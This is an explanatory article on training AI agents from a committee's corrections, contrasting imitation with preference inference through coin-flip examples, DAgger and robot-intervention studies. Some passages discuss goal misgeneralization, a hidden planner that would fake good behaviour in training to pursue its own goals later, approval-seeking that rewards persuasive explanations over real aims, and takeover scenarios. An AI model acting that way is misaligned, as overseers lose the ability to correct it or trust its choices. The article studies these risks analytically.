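# Whether agents trained on human corrections learn their overseers' preferences or copy their decisions

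## Copying a decision and learning the preference behind it

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, rather than only answering questions. The people who deploy an agent often keep some control over what it does. For example, the agent may propose an action, which a committee then approves, vetoes or replaces. A correction is an overseer's veto, replacement or edit of an action the agent took or proposed. Developers can train the agent on the record of approvals and corrections so that it needs less correcting in future.

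Such training can succeed in two ways. In imitation, the agent learns to output the decision the committee would make, without modeling why the committee makes it. In preference inference, the agent estimates the values that explain the committee's decisions, including how much risk the committee accepts, and acts on that estimate. The two kinds of agent behave alike on cases like those in the record but can do opposite things on new kinds of cases.

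Most parts of this arrangement already exist in ordinary software. In the review system that *AgentClick* (2026) presents, the agent drafts an email or a plan and waits for a person to edit or approve it in a browser. The system can store the edits in the agent's memory for later sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 73% of agent actions had a human in the loop, based on how the company's own model, Claude, classified a sample of nearly a million actions. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) also trained agents on people's changes. They followed 30 people through 600 writing and design tasks, and in one arm of the study they trained the agent to prefer the final version, after the person's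 edits and comments, over its own first attempt. The agents' unaided success rate in that arm rose by 4.5 to 20.9% within 20 tasks per person. Each agent in that study answered to one person. A committee adds difficulties because its members may want different things.

### Decision rules, utilities and attitudes to risk

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, defines a policy as a decision rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. Every agent has a policy in this sense, since it does something in each situation it meets. Imitation trains an agent to copy the committee's policy directly.

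Preference inference tries to recover the utility function behind a policy. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and an action's expected utility is the average of those numbers over its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A utility function and beliefs about the probabilities directly determine a policy, which is to take the action with the highest expected utility. Inferring the utility function from a policy is much harder.

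People with the same values and beliefs can still make different choices. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable new restaurant at more than twice dinner at a mediocre old one. Both think they have an even chance of getting a table at the new restaurant and are certain of one at the old. Nate tries for the new restaurant, while Kate chooses the old one. They differ in risk preference, which is how much expected gain a person will give up to avoid uncertainty. An AI assistant that knew only their restaurant rankings and the odds would make the same booking for both and get one of them wrong.

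Economists usually write this attitude into the utility function. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the curve of utility against money flattens, and an agent can prefer a sure sum to a gamble that pays more on average. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep risk attitudes separate from utilities, and the two do differ. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that someone who turns down a small chance of a very large sum may dislike risk, or may simply have no use for that much money. In the simple gambles below, a single curve of this kind can represent both motives.

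The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that someone finds exactly as good as the gamble, and it measures their risk preference. A coin flip for $100 or nothing pays $50 on average, so its certainty equivalent is $50 for a risk-neutral person, who considers only the average, and lower for a cautious person.

One family of risk preferences has an especially simple form. Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the utility of a gain of x dollars is

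u(x) = −exp(−ax)

and the certainty equivalent of a gamble X is

CE(X) = −(1/a) ln E[exp(−aX)]

where E stands for the probability-weighted average and a is a positive number. A larger a means more caution. The utilities come out negative, but only comparisons between them matter. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a research organisation's case for making AI systems cautious about resources, adds 1 to the formula, and every choice stays the same.

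"Constant" means that a CARA agent's risk aversion does not change with its wealth. If the agent already has w dollars, the utility of every outcome is multiplied by the same factor, exp(−aw), so the ranking of the options stays the same. An observer can therefore estimate a from the agent's choices without knowing how much money it has. Forethought notes that, among risk-averse preferences, only CARA gives choices that do not depend on what else the agent owns or expects.

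### A coin flip for $100

Suppose an agent faces a long series of choices of one form. It can take a sure sum, always in whole dollars, or a fair coin flip for $100 or nothing. The committee reverses the agent whenever it gambles with $39 or more on offer, and also whenever it plays safe with $37 or less on offer. It lets every other choice stand. (An offer of exactly $38 never comes up.)

The corrections run in both directions because, if the committee only vetoed gambles, an agent could avoid every veto by always taking the sure sum. The figures in this example come from *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same precaution in its descriptions of a risk-averse character for language models to learn. Half of its worked examples favour the safe option, such as a sure $40 over this same coin flip, and the other half favour the gamble,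 such as a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

Such a committee would often have to correct some current models. Mikaelson and colleagues offered language models a choice between a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing and sure sums of 5 to 15 tokens. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 9.49 for the much newer GPT-5.6, which they count as perfect risk neutrality. (The sure sums increased in whole tokens, which probably explains why the second figure is half a token below the coin flip's average payout of 10.) GPT-4.1's figure is about 38% of the prize, so if that ratio held at $100, the model would need almost no correction here. A risk-neutral model would choose the gamble over any sure sum under $50, so the committee would have to reverse its choice at every offer from $39 to $49. Another new model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, was more cautious, and its caution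 varied more with the setting. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict what a model does as a working agent.

Suppose two learners train on the committee's record. One, the copier, learns to take the sure sum if it is at least 38% of the prize. With a prize of $100, the threshold is $38, and this rule reproduces every decision the committee has made.

The other learner infers a CARA preference with a = 0.01. Its threshold takes two steps to work out:

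E[exp(−0.01X)] = 0.5 × exp(−1) + 0.5 × exp(0) ≈ 0.684

CE = −100 × ln(0.684) ≈ $38

So it gambles when the sure sum is $37 and declines the gamble when the sure sum is $39. It also reproduces every past decision. The two learners would still be equally accurate after a million more whole-dollar offers against the same $100 flip.

The copier is no less sophisticated than the CARA agent, since each has fitted one number to the record. The copier's number is the ratio between two dollar amounts on the page, and the CARA agent's number describes how fast extra dollars lose value to the committee. As long as the prize stays at $100, nobody can tell the two learners apart from the choices alone.

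### A different prize

The learners split as soon as the prize changes.

| Coin flip pays | Copier's threshold | CARA agent's threshold | Sure sum on offer | Copier | CARA agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $3.80 | about $4.88 | $4.50 | takes the sure sum | gambles |
| $100 | $38 | about $38 | $39 | takes the sure sum | takes the sure sum |
| $1,000 | $380 | about $69 | $100 | gambles | takes the sure sum |

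Over a range of $10 the CARA curve is nearly straight, so the agent values the small flip at close to its average payoff of $5. By $1,000 the curve is almost flat. Since exp(−10) is close to zero, the average in the formula is just over 0.5, and the certainty equivalent is about $69. Raising the prize from $1,000 to $1 million would add less than a cent to the certainty equivalent, because CARA utility has a ceiling and a $1,000 win nearly reaches it.

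If the committee has this CARA preference, the copier is too timid when little is at stake and too bold when a lot is. The example stipulates that preference, but real developers would have to find out what the committee wants. Other preferences fit the same record, including one that makes the 38% rule correct at every prize. Many people would also think it foolish to turn down an even chance of $1 million for the sake of $100. Forethought recommends CARA for an AI system's attitude to its own resources, on safety grounds, but concedes that the resulting trade-offs look unwise. For example, an agent with a = 0.01 prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe.

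### Cases without precedent

For choices the committee has already made, a table of past decisions would do. An agent is useful for cases that no one has ruled on, and there a wrong lesson from the record does the most damage. In the coin-flip example, the copier has a perfect record at a $100 prize but makes mistakes at other prizes. At $10, its worst mistake is to accept $3.80 in place of a flip that the CARA committee values at $4.88, a loss of about a dollar. At $1,000, it will pass up a sure $379 for a flip that the committee values at $69. At $1 million, it will pass up nearly $380,000 for a flip that the committee still values at $69.

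This is why economists have long wanted to know people's preferences. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which for many years has had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so economists could not infer the effect of a tax cut from past behaviour. One team estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute what the same buyers would do under other taxes. The team concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. These results are simulated, for a policy Denmark had not tried, and are only as reliable as the estimated preferences.

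Computer scientists draw the same contrast for machines. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the objective behind observed behaviour, while behavioural cloning replicates the behaviour directly. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) argue that a cloned policy is tied to the conditions it was trained in, but an inferred objective can in principle carry over to conditions that work differently. Dhoot and colleagues similarly wanted their risk-averse models to learn a standing preference that the models could apply for themselves in new situations, rather than a rule for one kind of prompt. Their experiments had mixed success.

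Rawat and Rust observe that a learner can pick up a decision rule from enough examples without assuming that the decisions were any good. To infer a preference, however, it has to assume that the decisions served some aim reasonably well. A committee that was tired, divided or misinformed may have had no single aim, but a learner that looks for one will probably infer one anyway.

A learner that infers a preference can also infer the wrong one and pursue it competently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives that name to cases in which a model keeps its abilities in a new setting but behaves in a way that fits a goal other than the intended one. Good behaviour in training cannot rule this out, because several goals may be consistent with that behaviour. Forethought stresses that accurate feedback does not rule it out either, since a system that always received the correct reward may still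 have learned another goal that led to the same behaviour. In the coin-flip example, a learner that inferred CARA from a committee with a different preference would make its mistakes at $1,000 just as confidently as the copier does.

Developers also cannot count on a person being there to catch the mistake. In Anthropic's data, people had some involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic thinks this is probably partly because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Many complex tasks are surely also unprecedented, though not all are.

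Anyone who trains an agent on a committee's corrections has three questions to answer. What leads an agent to copy the committee's decisions or to infer the preference behind them? If the agent agrees with the committee on every past case, how can its developers tell which it has done? And how much should the agent and its developers still rely on human judgement, when the committee can be wrong too?

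## Learning by copying corrections or predicting approval

To train an agent by imitation, developers turn the committee's record into labelled examples. Each example pairs a situation with the agent's action or, if the committee replaced that action, with the replacement. The developers then fit a model that predicts the action from the situation. The agent then works alone and takes the action the model predicts.

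The coin-flip example has only two possible actions, so a veto of one is a label for the other. In tasks with more options, a veto alone doesn't show which action is right. If the committee vetoes an email without rewriting it, the developers know one email the agent should not send, but to train it by imitation they need an example of what it should send. A committee may also let an action stand because it is good enough, though no member would have chosen it. An agent trained to imitate many such approved actions partly copies its own earlier habits.

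### Behavioural cloning and compounding errors

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains an agent on a fixed set of examples of an expert doing the task. "Expert" means whoever supplies the labels, skilled or not. The examples cover only the situations the expert got into. A driver who never leaves the lane gives no examples of how to get back into it, so an agent trained on those examples may make a much worse mistake after drifting out.

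Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe how far such errors can compound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the agent disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε in the expert's own situations. Then

cost of agent ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

and in some tasks the extra cost really does grow with the square of T. For example, take an agent that errs on one step in a thousand in a task of 100 steps. If each mistake stood alone, it would make 0.1 mistakes per task on average. If the first mistake threw off every later step, it would make about 5, and doubling the length of the task would raise that to about 19.

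This problem doesn't arise with the coin flips, because the next offer does not depend on the agent's last choice. It is more likely to affect a coding agent, because a bad edit changes the files the agent works with from then on.

Later work has made cloning look better than this bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, a standard training objective that penalises a model for giving the expert's action a low probability. They showed that the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's need only grow in proportion to T if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner uses one policy throughout. Interactive corrections cannot improve on this result without further assumptions, though the researchers think corrections probably do help in practice.

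Their main results assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that cloning's performance depended strongly on task length in problems where the learner sees only part of the situation, and suggests that a learner's inability to represent the expert may be the deeper cause of compounding errors. An agent that copies a committee often sees only part of the situation, because the members may know or discuss things that never reach it. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), errors can grow exponentially with task length when actions are continuous, like steering angles, but at most polynomially when they are discrete, like a language model's words.

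### Corrections in the situations the agent reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first clones the expert and then does the task itself. The expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The developers add these labels to all the earlier ones, train a new policy on the whole set, and repeat. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert as judging whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done. A committee that reviews an agent's proposals already does nearly the same job.

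The benefit depends on whether mistakes are reversible. If the agent's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. For example, u is small for a bad draft that someone can still edit, but it may be close to T for a bad payment that nobody can recall, and the guarantee is then no better than cloning's.

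DAgger works less well with human experts than with software experts. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer badly when their steering has no effect, or takes effect only some of the time, which makes their labels worse. In human-gated DAgger, a person watches the car drive, takes the wheel when it gets into danger, steers it back to safety and returns control. Only the person's actions during these takeovers become new labels.

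Kelly and colleagues tried the methods on a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles. All three policies started from the same 10,000 human labels and then trained on more. In the test, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, the DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the human-gated policy did neither. They acknowledge that the test was too small to provide strong statistical evidence.

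Researchers still use both methods. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied DAgger to software agents in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. Either the student model or a larger teacher model acted at each turn, with the student acting more often as training went on. The teacher always supplied the label. A small student trained this way fixed 27.3% of the bugs in a standard test, compared with 22.9% for one trained only to copy the teacher's successful runs. Few committees could label every turn of every task, as the teacher did.

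*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports three rounds of human-gated DAgger on robot policies, with 40 corrections in each round. The corrections reduced compounding errors less when the expert's actions depended on more than the current state. A committee that remembers its earlier rulings is such an expert, unless the agent can see those rulings too.

Unlike preference inference, including methods that treat corrections as evidence of a preference, these methods have the advantage of not assuming that the expert is rational. The expert in Foster and colleagues' analysis may follow any policy, and the bounds of Ross and colleagues hold for any cost function within the stated range. But the guarantees only compare the agent with its expert, so an agent that closely copies a bad committee will make bad decisions.

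### Predicting approval

Imitation becomes a problem when the agent cannot do what its overseers would do. In *Against mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that the outcome then depends on how the agent approximates their behaviour. For example, a robot that can reproduce only some of a surgeon's movements might do far more harm than one that leaves the patient alone. Christiano thinks a sensible response is to have the agent maximise something, such as a rater's score for its actions.

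In approval prediction, the agent learns to predict how an overseer would rate its actions. Christiano's approval-directed agent estimates the rating that an overseer would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer only has to recognise a good action, whereas imitation requires the overseer to produce one. The agent also differs from one that pursues an inferred goal, because the overseer rates actions rather than outcomes. In chess, it plays the moves that its overseer considers good, even if other moves would win faster.

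This limits the agent to actions that look good both to it and to its overseer, a drawback Christiano accepts. But the overseer does not have to judge the whole future that an action leads to, and mistakes in the setup may be less dangerous. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, Christiano expects the agent to behave carelessly too, rather than pursue a wrong goal against the overseer's wishes.

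The scale of the ratings matters a great deal when actions are risky. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent believes the overseer knows whether the bridge is sound. If the overseer always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying off the bridge, so the agent crosses. A record of approvals and vetoes has the same form, so an agent trained on it can learn to choose the action most likely to be approved, however bad the rare failure would be. Overseers can avoid this by judging the decision on what the agent knew, or by rating a disastrous action much lower than a merely inferior one.

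### Whether an approval-seeker would infer preferences

Some researchers objected to approval-directed agents because they thought goals were easier to learn than good policies, and more useful. Christiano replied that the two kinds of learning are complements. For example, a simple way to earn the approval of alien overseers is to watch how they behave, work out what they value by inverse reinforcement learning, and help them get it. An approval-directed agent can use the same strategy, so over the long run it should earn at least as much approval as an agent built to infer preferences. It can also drop the inferred utility function when it predicts that the overseers would object to the results.

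Ratings are scarce, but Christiano thinks the agent would need only a few. It could learn most of what it needs to know from ordinary observations of what people do and what their actions lead to. The ratings would then confirm that the overseers approve of actions that lead to outcomes they want.

This seems right about what a capable agent could do, but what an agent will learn depends on what the committee's record contains. If an approval predictor is trained only on the coin flips for $100, nothing in its data favors the CARA curve over the 38% rule. To favor the curve, the record would need to include ratings of choices on which the two differ, such as flips for other prizes.

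Evidence from elsewhere could fill the gap, and Christiano's argument relies on such evidence. A language model has learned a lot from its training text about how people in general treat money and risk, but that may be little help in predicting how much risk five particular people accept on behalf of their organisation. Other decisions at different stakes, made by the same committee or by its members in the same role, would help.

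The argument also assumes that the committee's approval depends on outcomes. If the committee tends to approve whatever comes with a confident explanation, an accurate predictor of approval will learn to base its predictions on how confident the explanation sounds. An agent that inferred the committee's real aims and acted on them would then sometimes get lower ratings than one that wrote persuasively, so learning to predict approval would compete with learning what the committee wants.

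The phrase "long run" in Christiano's argument also matters. If the committee keeps rating actions as new cases arise, an agent that predicts approval badly at $1,000 will get low ratings there and can improve, but it makes its first decision at $1,000 before it receives any of those ratings. So the argument gives a reason to expect that a capable agent with varied data and continuing feedback will infer preferences, but an agent trained on a narrow record of past corrections may learn only to copy verdicts.

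### The case for stopping at imitation

Some researchers would prefer that very capable agents not pursue inferred goals at all. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of humans would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. Nobody has ever taken total control of humanity, and very few people who did would accept its extinction. An imitator that took control and accepted extinction would be easy to tell apart from a person, so it would have failed badly at the task it was trained for. Cohen and Hutter are much more worried about agents that plan over the long term, because developers train those agents to be competent rather than to resemble people.

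David Krueger argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that human decisions result from planning, so a competent imitator should learn an approximate version of the planning process. A sufficiently good copier of a committee might then contain something close to the committee's goals. The danger is that it might plan better than people do, because "achieve this goal optimally" can be a simpler description of some decisions than "achieve it as a person would". Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to fit all of its data, and that even very thorough human planning is very different from optimal planning. They also doubt that anyone could assemble a dataset of purely optimal plans, since people cannot recognise them. That is plausible for long-term plans, though the coin-flip committee's decisions are all optimal for a CARA agent.

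Another worry is that a hidden planner inside the imitator would copy people faithfully during training so that it could pursue its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a planner would do nothing useful in training except pass on the output of the part that predicts people, so further training should tend to replace it with something simpler. They do not consider the argument conclusive, because it depends on how developers build the network.

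Matthew Barnett pointed out a weakness in their main argument in a comment on Grilo (2024), a forum post that shared a draft of the paper. Nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so there is no data on what people would do with that ability. Grilo replied that few people would want extinction, and that a good imitator would also share the human habit of gaining power gradually. Barnett answered that people gain power gradually because they cannot gain it faster. He still thinks imitation is probably safe, but his reason is that it is unlikely to produce extremely powerful systems.

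Barnett seems to be right about the evidence, which has the same gap as the coin-flip record, where only one prize is covered. Geoffrey Miller added that some people do want human extinction, and an agent might imitate them. Developers can choose a committee whose members don't want extinction, but a language model has usually learned from many other people first. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that such a model may infer that a certain type of person would have a certain goal, and then produce words that serve that goal.

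The case for imitation also does not carry over directly to today's leading models, which are not pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes them as agents trained to earn reward, with a penalty for straying too far from a model that only predicts. The paper argues that this penalty does not reliably prevent behaviour that people would find unacceptable.

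### Copied mistakes and unfamiliar cases

An imitator copies its overseers' methods as well as their aims. If a hiring committee wants capable staff but screens applicants by university, its imitator will do the same. An agent that inferred the committee's aim might find a better test of ability, or one the committee would never allow. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and that imitators that outperform their source usually do so only by acting faster and more consistently.

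The agent also learns its overseers' plain errors. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) criticises DAgger for trusting its teacher completely, and adds that many of an agent's actions prove right or wrong only later. A committee that must rule on each step before seeing the result will misjudge some steps, and the agent will learn those misjudgments as correct answers.

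Imitation also gives no general rule for situations unlike those in the record. Kelly and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a situation was by training several networks on the same data and comparing their outputs. They based a threshold on how much the outputs differed when people had taken the wheel. In simulation, the collision rate was about 12 times as high when the car started above the threshold as when it started below it.

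An imitator can handle such cases more safely if it can ask the demonstrator for help. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues (2021) designed an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the demonstrator might take. These estimates sum to less than one, and the imitator asks for a demonstration with the remaining probability. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability with the imitator in charge is also limited.

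Without such help, an imitator learns about new cases only as corrections arrive. Suppose the copier chooses a coin flip for $1,000 over a sure $100, and the coin-flip committee changes the choice to the sure $100. After enough such corrections, the copier will have a second threshold, near $69, for $1,000 flips, but it could still get a flip for $10,000 badly wrong.

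## Inferring a preference from when and how people correct

An agent that infers preferences can use an overseer's ruling on a $1,000 coin flip to decide what to do about a $10,000 one. To do this, it usually assumes that overseers choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always.

### Updating on a correction

Suppose a candidate utility function U gives a number to each option the committee has. Under the softmax model, which many researchers call the Boltzmann model, the probability that the committee chooses option c is

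P(c | U) = exp(βU(c)) / Σ exp(βU(c′))

where the sum covers every option c′ that the committee could have chosen. The number β describes how reliably the committee picks what it values. If β is zero, it picks at random, and if β is very large, it almost always picks the best option.

The agent starts with a probability for each candidate utility function and updates it by Bayes' rule after a correction. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the committee's choice under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to one.

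For example, suppose a coding agent proposes to release a software update at once. The committee can let the release go ahead, order a day of testing first, or cancel the release. The agent considers two candidates: either the committee cares more about speed, or it cares more about reliability. With β = 1, the model gives these probabilities:

| Committee's choice | Utility if it prefers speed | Probability | Utility if it prefers reliability | Probability |
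|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Test for a day first | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.665 |
| Cancel the release | 0 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.245 |

The committee orders the tests. If the agent began with even odds, the probability that the committee prefers reliability is now

0.665 / (0.665 + 0.245) ≈ 0.73

A second correction of the same kind raises it to 88%. With β = 3, a single correction would raise it to 95%, so an agent that overestimates its committee's consistency can become confident in a conclusion because of a single mistaken correction. The multiplication is also valid only if each correction is separate evidence. If the committee ordered the second round of tests only because it had ordered the first, 88% is too high.

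*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that this formula can cover many kinds of feedback, including demonstrations, comparisons and a push to a robot's arm. To apply it, the agent has to know which options the person had and what each would have led to. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing instead, so the robot can infer that stopping there was better than carrying on.

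The agent often cannot observe which options the overseer had and may guess them wrong. Suppose a committee replaces the supplier the agent chose with an expensive one. If the agent does not know that the cheapest supplier has closed, it may conclude that the committee cares little about price.

Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming only that a person's choices come, on average, within a fixed margin of the best option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the model is popular but has critics. Some recent studies of corrections also provide evidence against its simplest versions.

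### Replacement, timing and silence

A correction can carry three kinds of evidence. Suppose the committee watches the coding agent prepare its release all afternoon, steps in just as the agent skips the tests, and has it spend a day testing instead. The replacement shows that the committee prefers a day of testing to an immediate release. The timing suggests that the skipped tests were the problem. Because the committee didn't step in earlier, what the agent did before then, such as changing the code, may have been acceptable.

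The form of a correction can be evidence of a preference too. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who switches a robot off has also chosen not to redirect it, which suggests that stopping was the better correction.

Silence is the hardest of these signals to interpret. Suppose the committee lets the update go out at once. Under the softmax model with β = 1, the probability that the committee prefers speed rises from 50% to 88% if it reads every proposal. If it reads only half and the rest go through unread, a committee that prefers reliability would let an immediate release through about 55% of the time, compared with 83% for one that prefers speed. The probability that the committee prefers speed then rises only to 60%. This inattention doesn't weaken the evidence from a correction, because the committee can't correct a proposal it hasn't read.

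The committee may also have noticed a fault and thought it too small to bother correcting. Suppose every correction takes effort worth 2 units on the utility scale. Silence then raises the probability of a preference for speed only to 69%. A correction becomes stronger evidence because the committee made the effort to issue it. An order for tests now raises the probability of a preference for reliability to 90% instead of 73%. To make these adjustments, the agent has to know how often the committee pays attention and how much effort a correction takes. Developers can learn something about attention by logging whether anyone opened a proposal, but not from a list of verdicts alone.

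Researchers also have difficulty interpreting silence. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, asked people to edit AI-written summaries to suit a particular audience. Sixteen participants left the first summary unchanged. The researchers assumed that the first summary always needed edits, so they took this as a sign that these people were not taking the task seriously and excluded them, though a writing assistant could easily have taken it for approval. The study's conclusions held up under looser exclusion rules.

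### A study of 876 corrections

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested what can be inferred from the movement a person substitutes for the robot's and from when they step in. The data came from an experiment in which 120 people supervised a robot arm that put blocks into holes of matching shape and colour. The robot sometimes aimed slightly off target or at the wrong hole, and people could take hold of the arm and move it at any time. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them a bonus, but the robot was following preset paths. Wang and Fitzgerald used the 876 corrections made during the first 90% of the robot's planned path, so that they had enough movement to study before and after each one.

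They turned each correction into preference pairs, in which one piece of robot behaviour ranks above another. They then trained a small neural network as a value function, which scores each state of the robot. The network learned to score the preferred member of each pair higher. As in the softmax model, a larger difference between two scores makes the preference more probable.

To infer a preference from how people correct, Wang and Fitzgerald ranked the corrected path above the path the robot would otherwise have followed, comparing the two either by average value or at 30 matched points. To infer one from when people correct, they tried two hypotheses about the moments before a correction. Either the value of the robot's behaviour falls at every step until the person steps in, or it rises to a peak and then falls. None of these methods assumes that the corrected path was the best possible.

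They compared the preference pairs with an explicit model of intervention, which they adapted from an earlier method called MILE. In this model,

P(person steps in) = Φ((V_h − V_r − c) / σ)

where V_h is the value of the current state by the person's own preferences, V_r is the value the person expects from the robot, c is a threshold and σ is the amount of noise. Φ converts the result into a probability. The threshold gives the model a way to represent differences too small to act on. A softmax formula then covers the path the person chooses after stepping in.

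Nobody can observe a person's true value function, so Wang and Fitzgerald scored the methods on two tasks that a good value function should help with: inferring where the block should go and predicting how soon the person would step in. The table gives the errors from the runs they used to choose their settings.

| Source of the preference pairs | Error in inferring the goal | Error in forecasting the correction |
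|---|---|---|
| Corrected path above planned path, on average | 0.703 | 1.12 seconds |
| Corrected path above planned path, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |
| Value falls until the person steps in | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |
| Value peaks, then falls | 0.239 | 1.11 seconds |

The goal error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities of the possible locations equal the target probabilities. The point-by-point replacement pairs were best for finding the goal, and the steadily falling value was best for forecasting corrections. In the final comparison, combining the two did about as well on each task as the better one alone. The combination beat the adapted MILE model on both tasks and worked about as well on people whose corrections it had not trained on.

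These results show that both signals contain usable information, but they are weaker evidence that the network learned what people value. Wang and Fitzgerald trained the value functions to point to the correct goal, which the experiment had set for everyone. Good results on new people may therefore reflect the shared task rather than personal preferences. A good imitator could also forecast corrections, since this means predicting what an overseer will do. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet let a robot act on the values it learned, which they name as the next step.

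### Why people step in when they do

Timing is most useful before a correction is complete. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used data from the same experiment to predict the goal from where a person first gripped the arm and which way they began to move it. Knowing when the person stepped in improved the prediction for corrections in the first 90% of the path. It made the prediction worse when the latest corrections were included, since by then people were often gripping the arm close to the goal. Timing added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually let go very near the right place.

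The researchers also tried to predict when people would correct the robot. A model that used only the efficiency of the robot's path, in keeping with the Boltzmann approach, did worse than one that used seven features of the motion, including how steadily the robot moved and how clearly its path showed where it was heading. The same group had previously found that people step in earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot appears more competent. The timing of corrections therefore seems to depend on people's expectations of a robot as well as their preferences.

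*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that people tended to step in after a robot had stalled or lost ground. Eight people supervised simulated robots as they learned three tasks. The researchers judged the robots' actions using value estimates from a separate reference policy trained for each task. By this measure, the robot's current action was about as good when people stepped in as when they did not. Its recent progress distinguished the two cases much better.

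On held-out data, a rule based on recent progress caught 61% of interventions, compared with 45% for a rule based on how poor the current action was. But only 17.5% of the interventions predicted by the progress rule were real, compared with 11% for the other rule and 8% for random guesses made at the actual intervention rate. Stalled progress therefore explains only part of when people intervene.

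A committee might behave similarly. Suppose an agent has been negotiating with a supplier for a week, and the committee vetoes its tenth email. That email may be no worse than the first nine, and the committee may have lost patience with the negotiation. An agent that blames the tenth email will look for a fault in the wording and may wrongly conclude that the committee liked the first nine.

People's corrections were often poor, too. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimate that the average corrective action led to a route about three times as long as the best one, compared with about twice as long for people's demonstrations. In 30% of the stretches when people had control, the robot ended up further from success. This measure only counts progress towards finishing the task, so a person who moved the arm slowly to keep it clear of an obstacle could score badly while doing what they preferred.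 Still, it would be risky to assume a high β for these people.

Teegavarapu and colleagues propose a method in which a robot uses corrections as hints about what to try, but learns from a separate signal of whether it completed the task. The method outperformed several others that rely more on the corrections. A committee's record may contain no such signal, particularly if the committee's judgement is the only available measure of success.

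Another way to make timing easier to interpret is to show people what the agent is about to do. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) showed people a simulated car's predicted path for the next ten steps, and they took over if that path led to trouble. The method assumes that the person would prefer their own action to the agent's both at the moment of takeover and at the next few predicted positions, so one correction produces several preference pairs. With real people supervising, the agent succeeded in 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, compared with 46% for the best rival method.

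The rejected actions contributed to this result. In tests where a trained AI driver replaced the human expert, the agent reached 81% success with the full method and 42% when it only cloned the expert's actions. Pairs that extended four steps ahead worked best. Beyond that, the expert's current action was less likely to be the right one.

Cai and colleagues assume that the expert's corrections are optimal, but the evidence from the robot tasks casts doubt on this. Their method trains the agent's policy directly to favour the expert's action over the rejected one, without estimating a utility or value function. An agent can therefore learn from preference pairs without inferring the preference behind them.

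### Learning from edits to text

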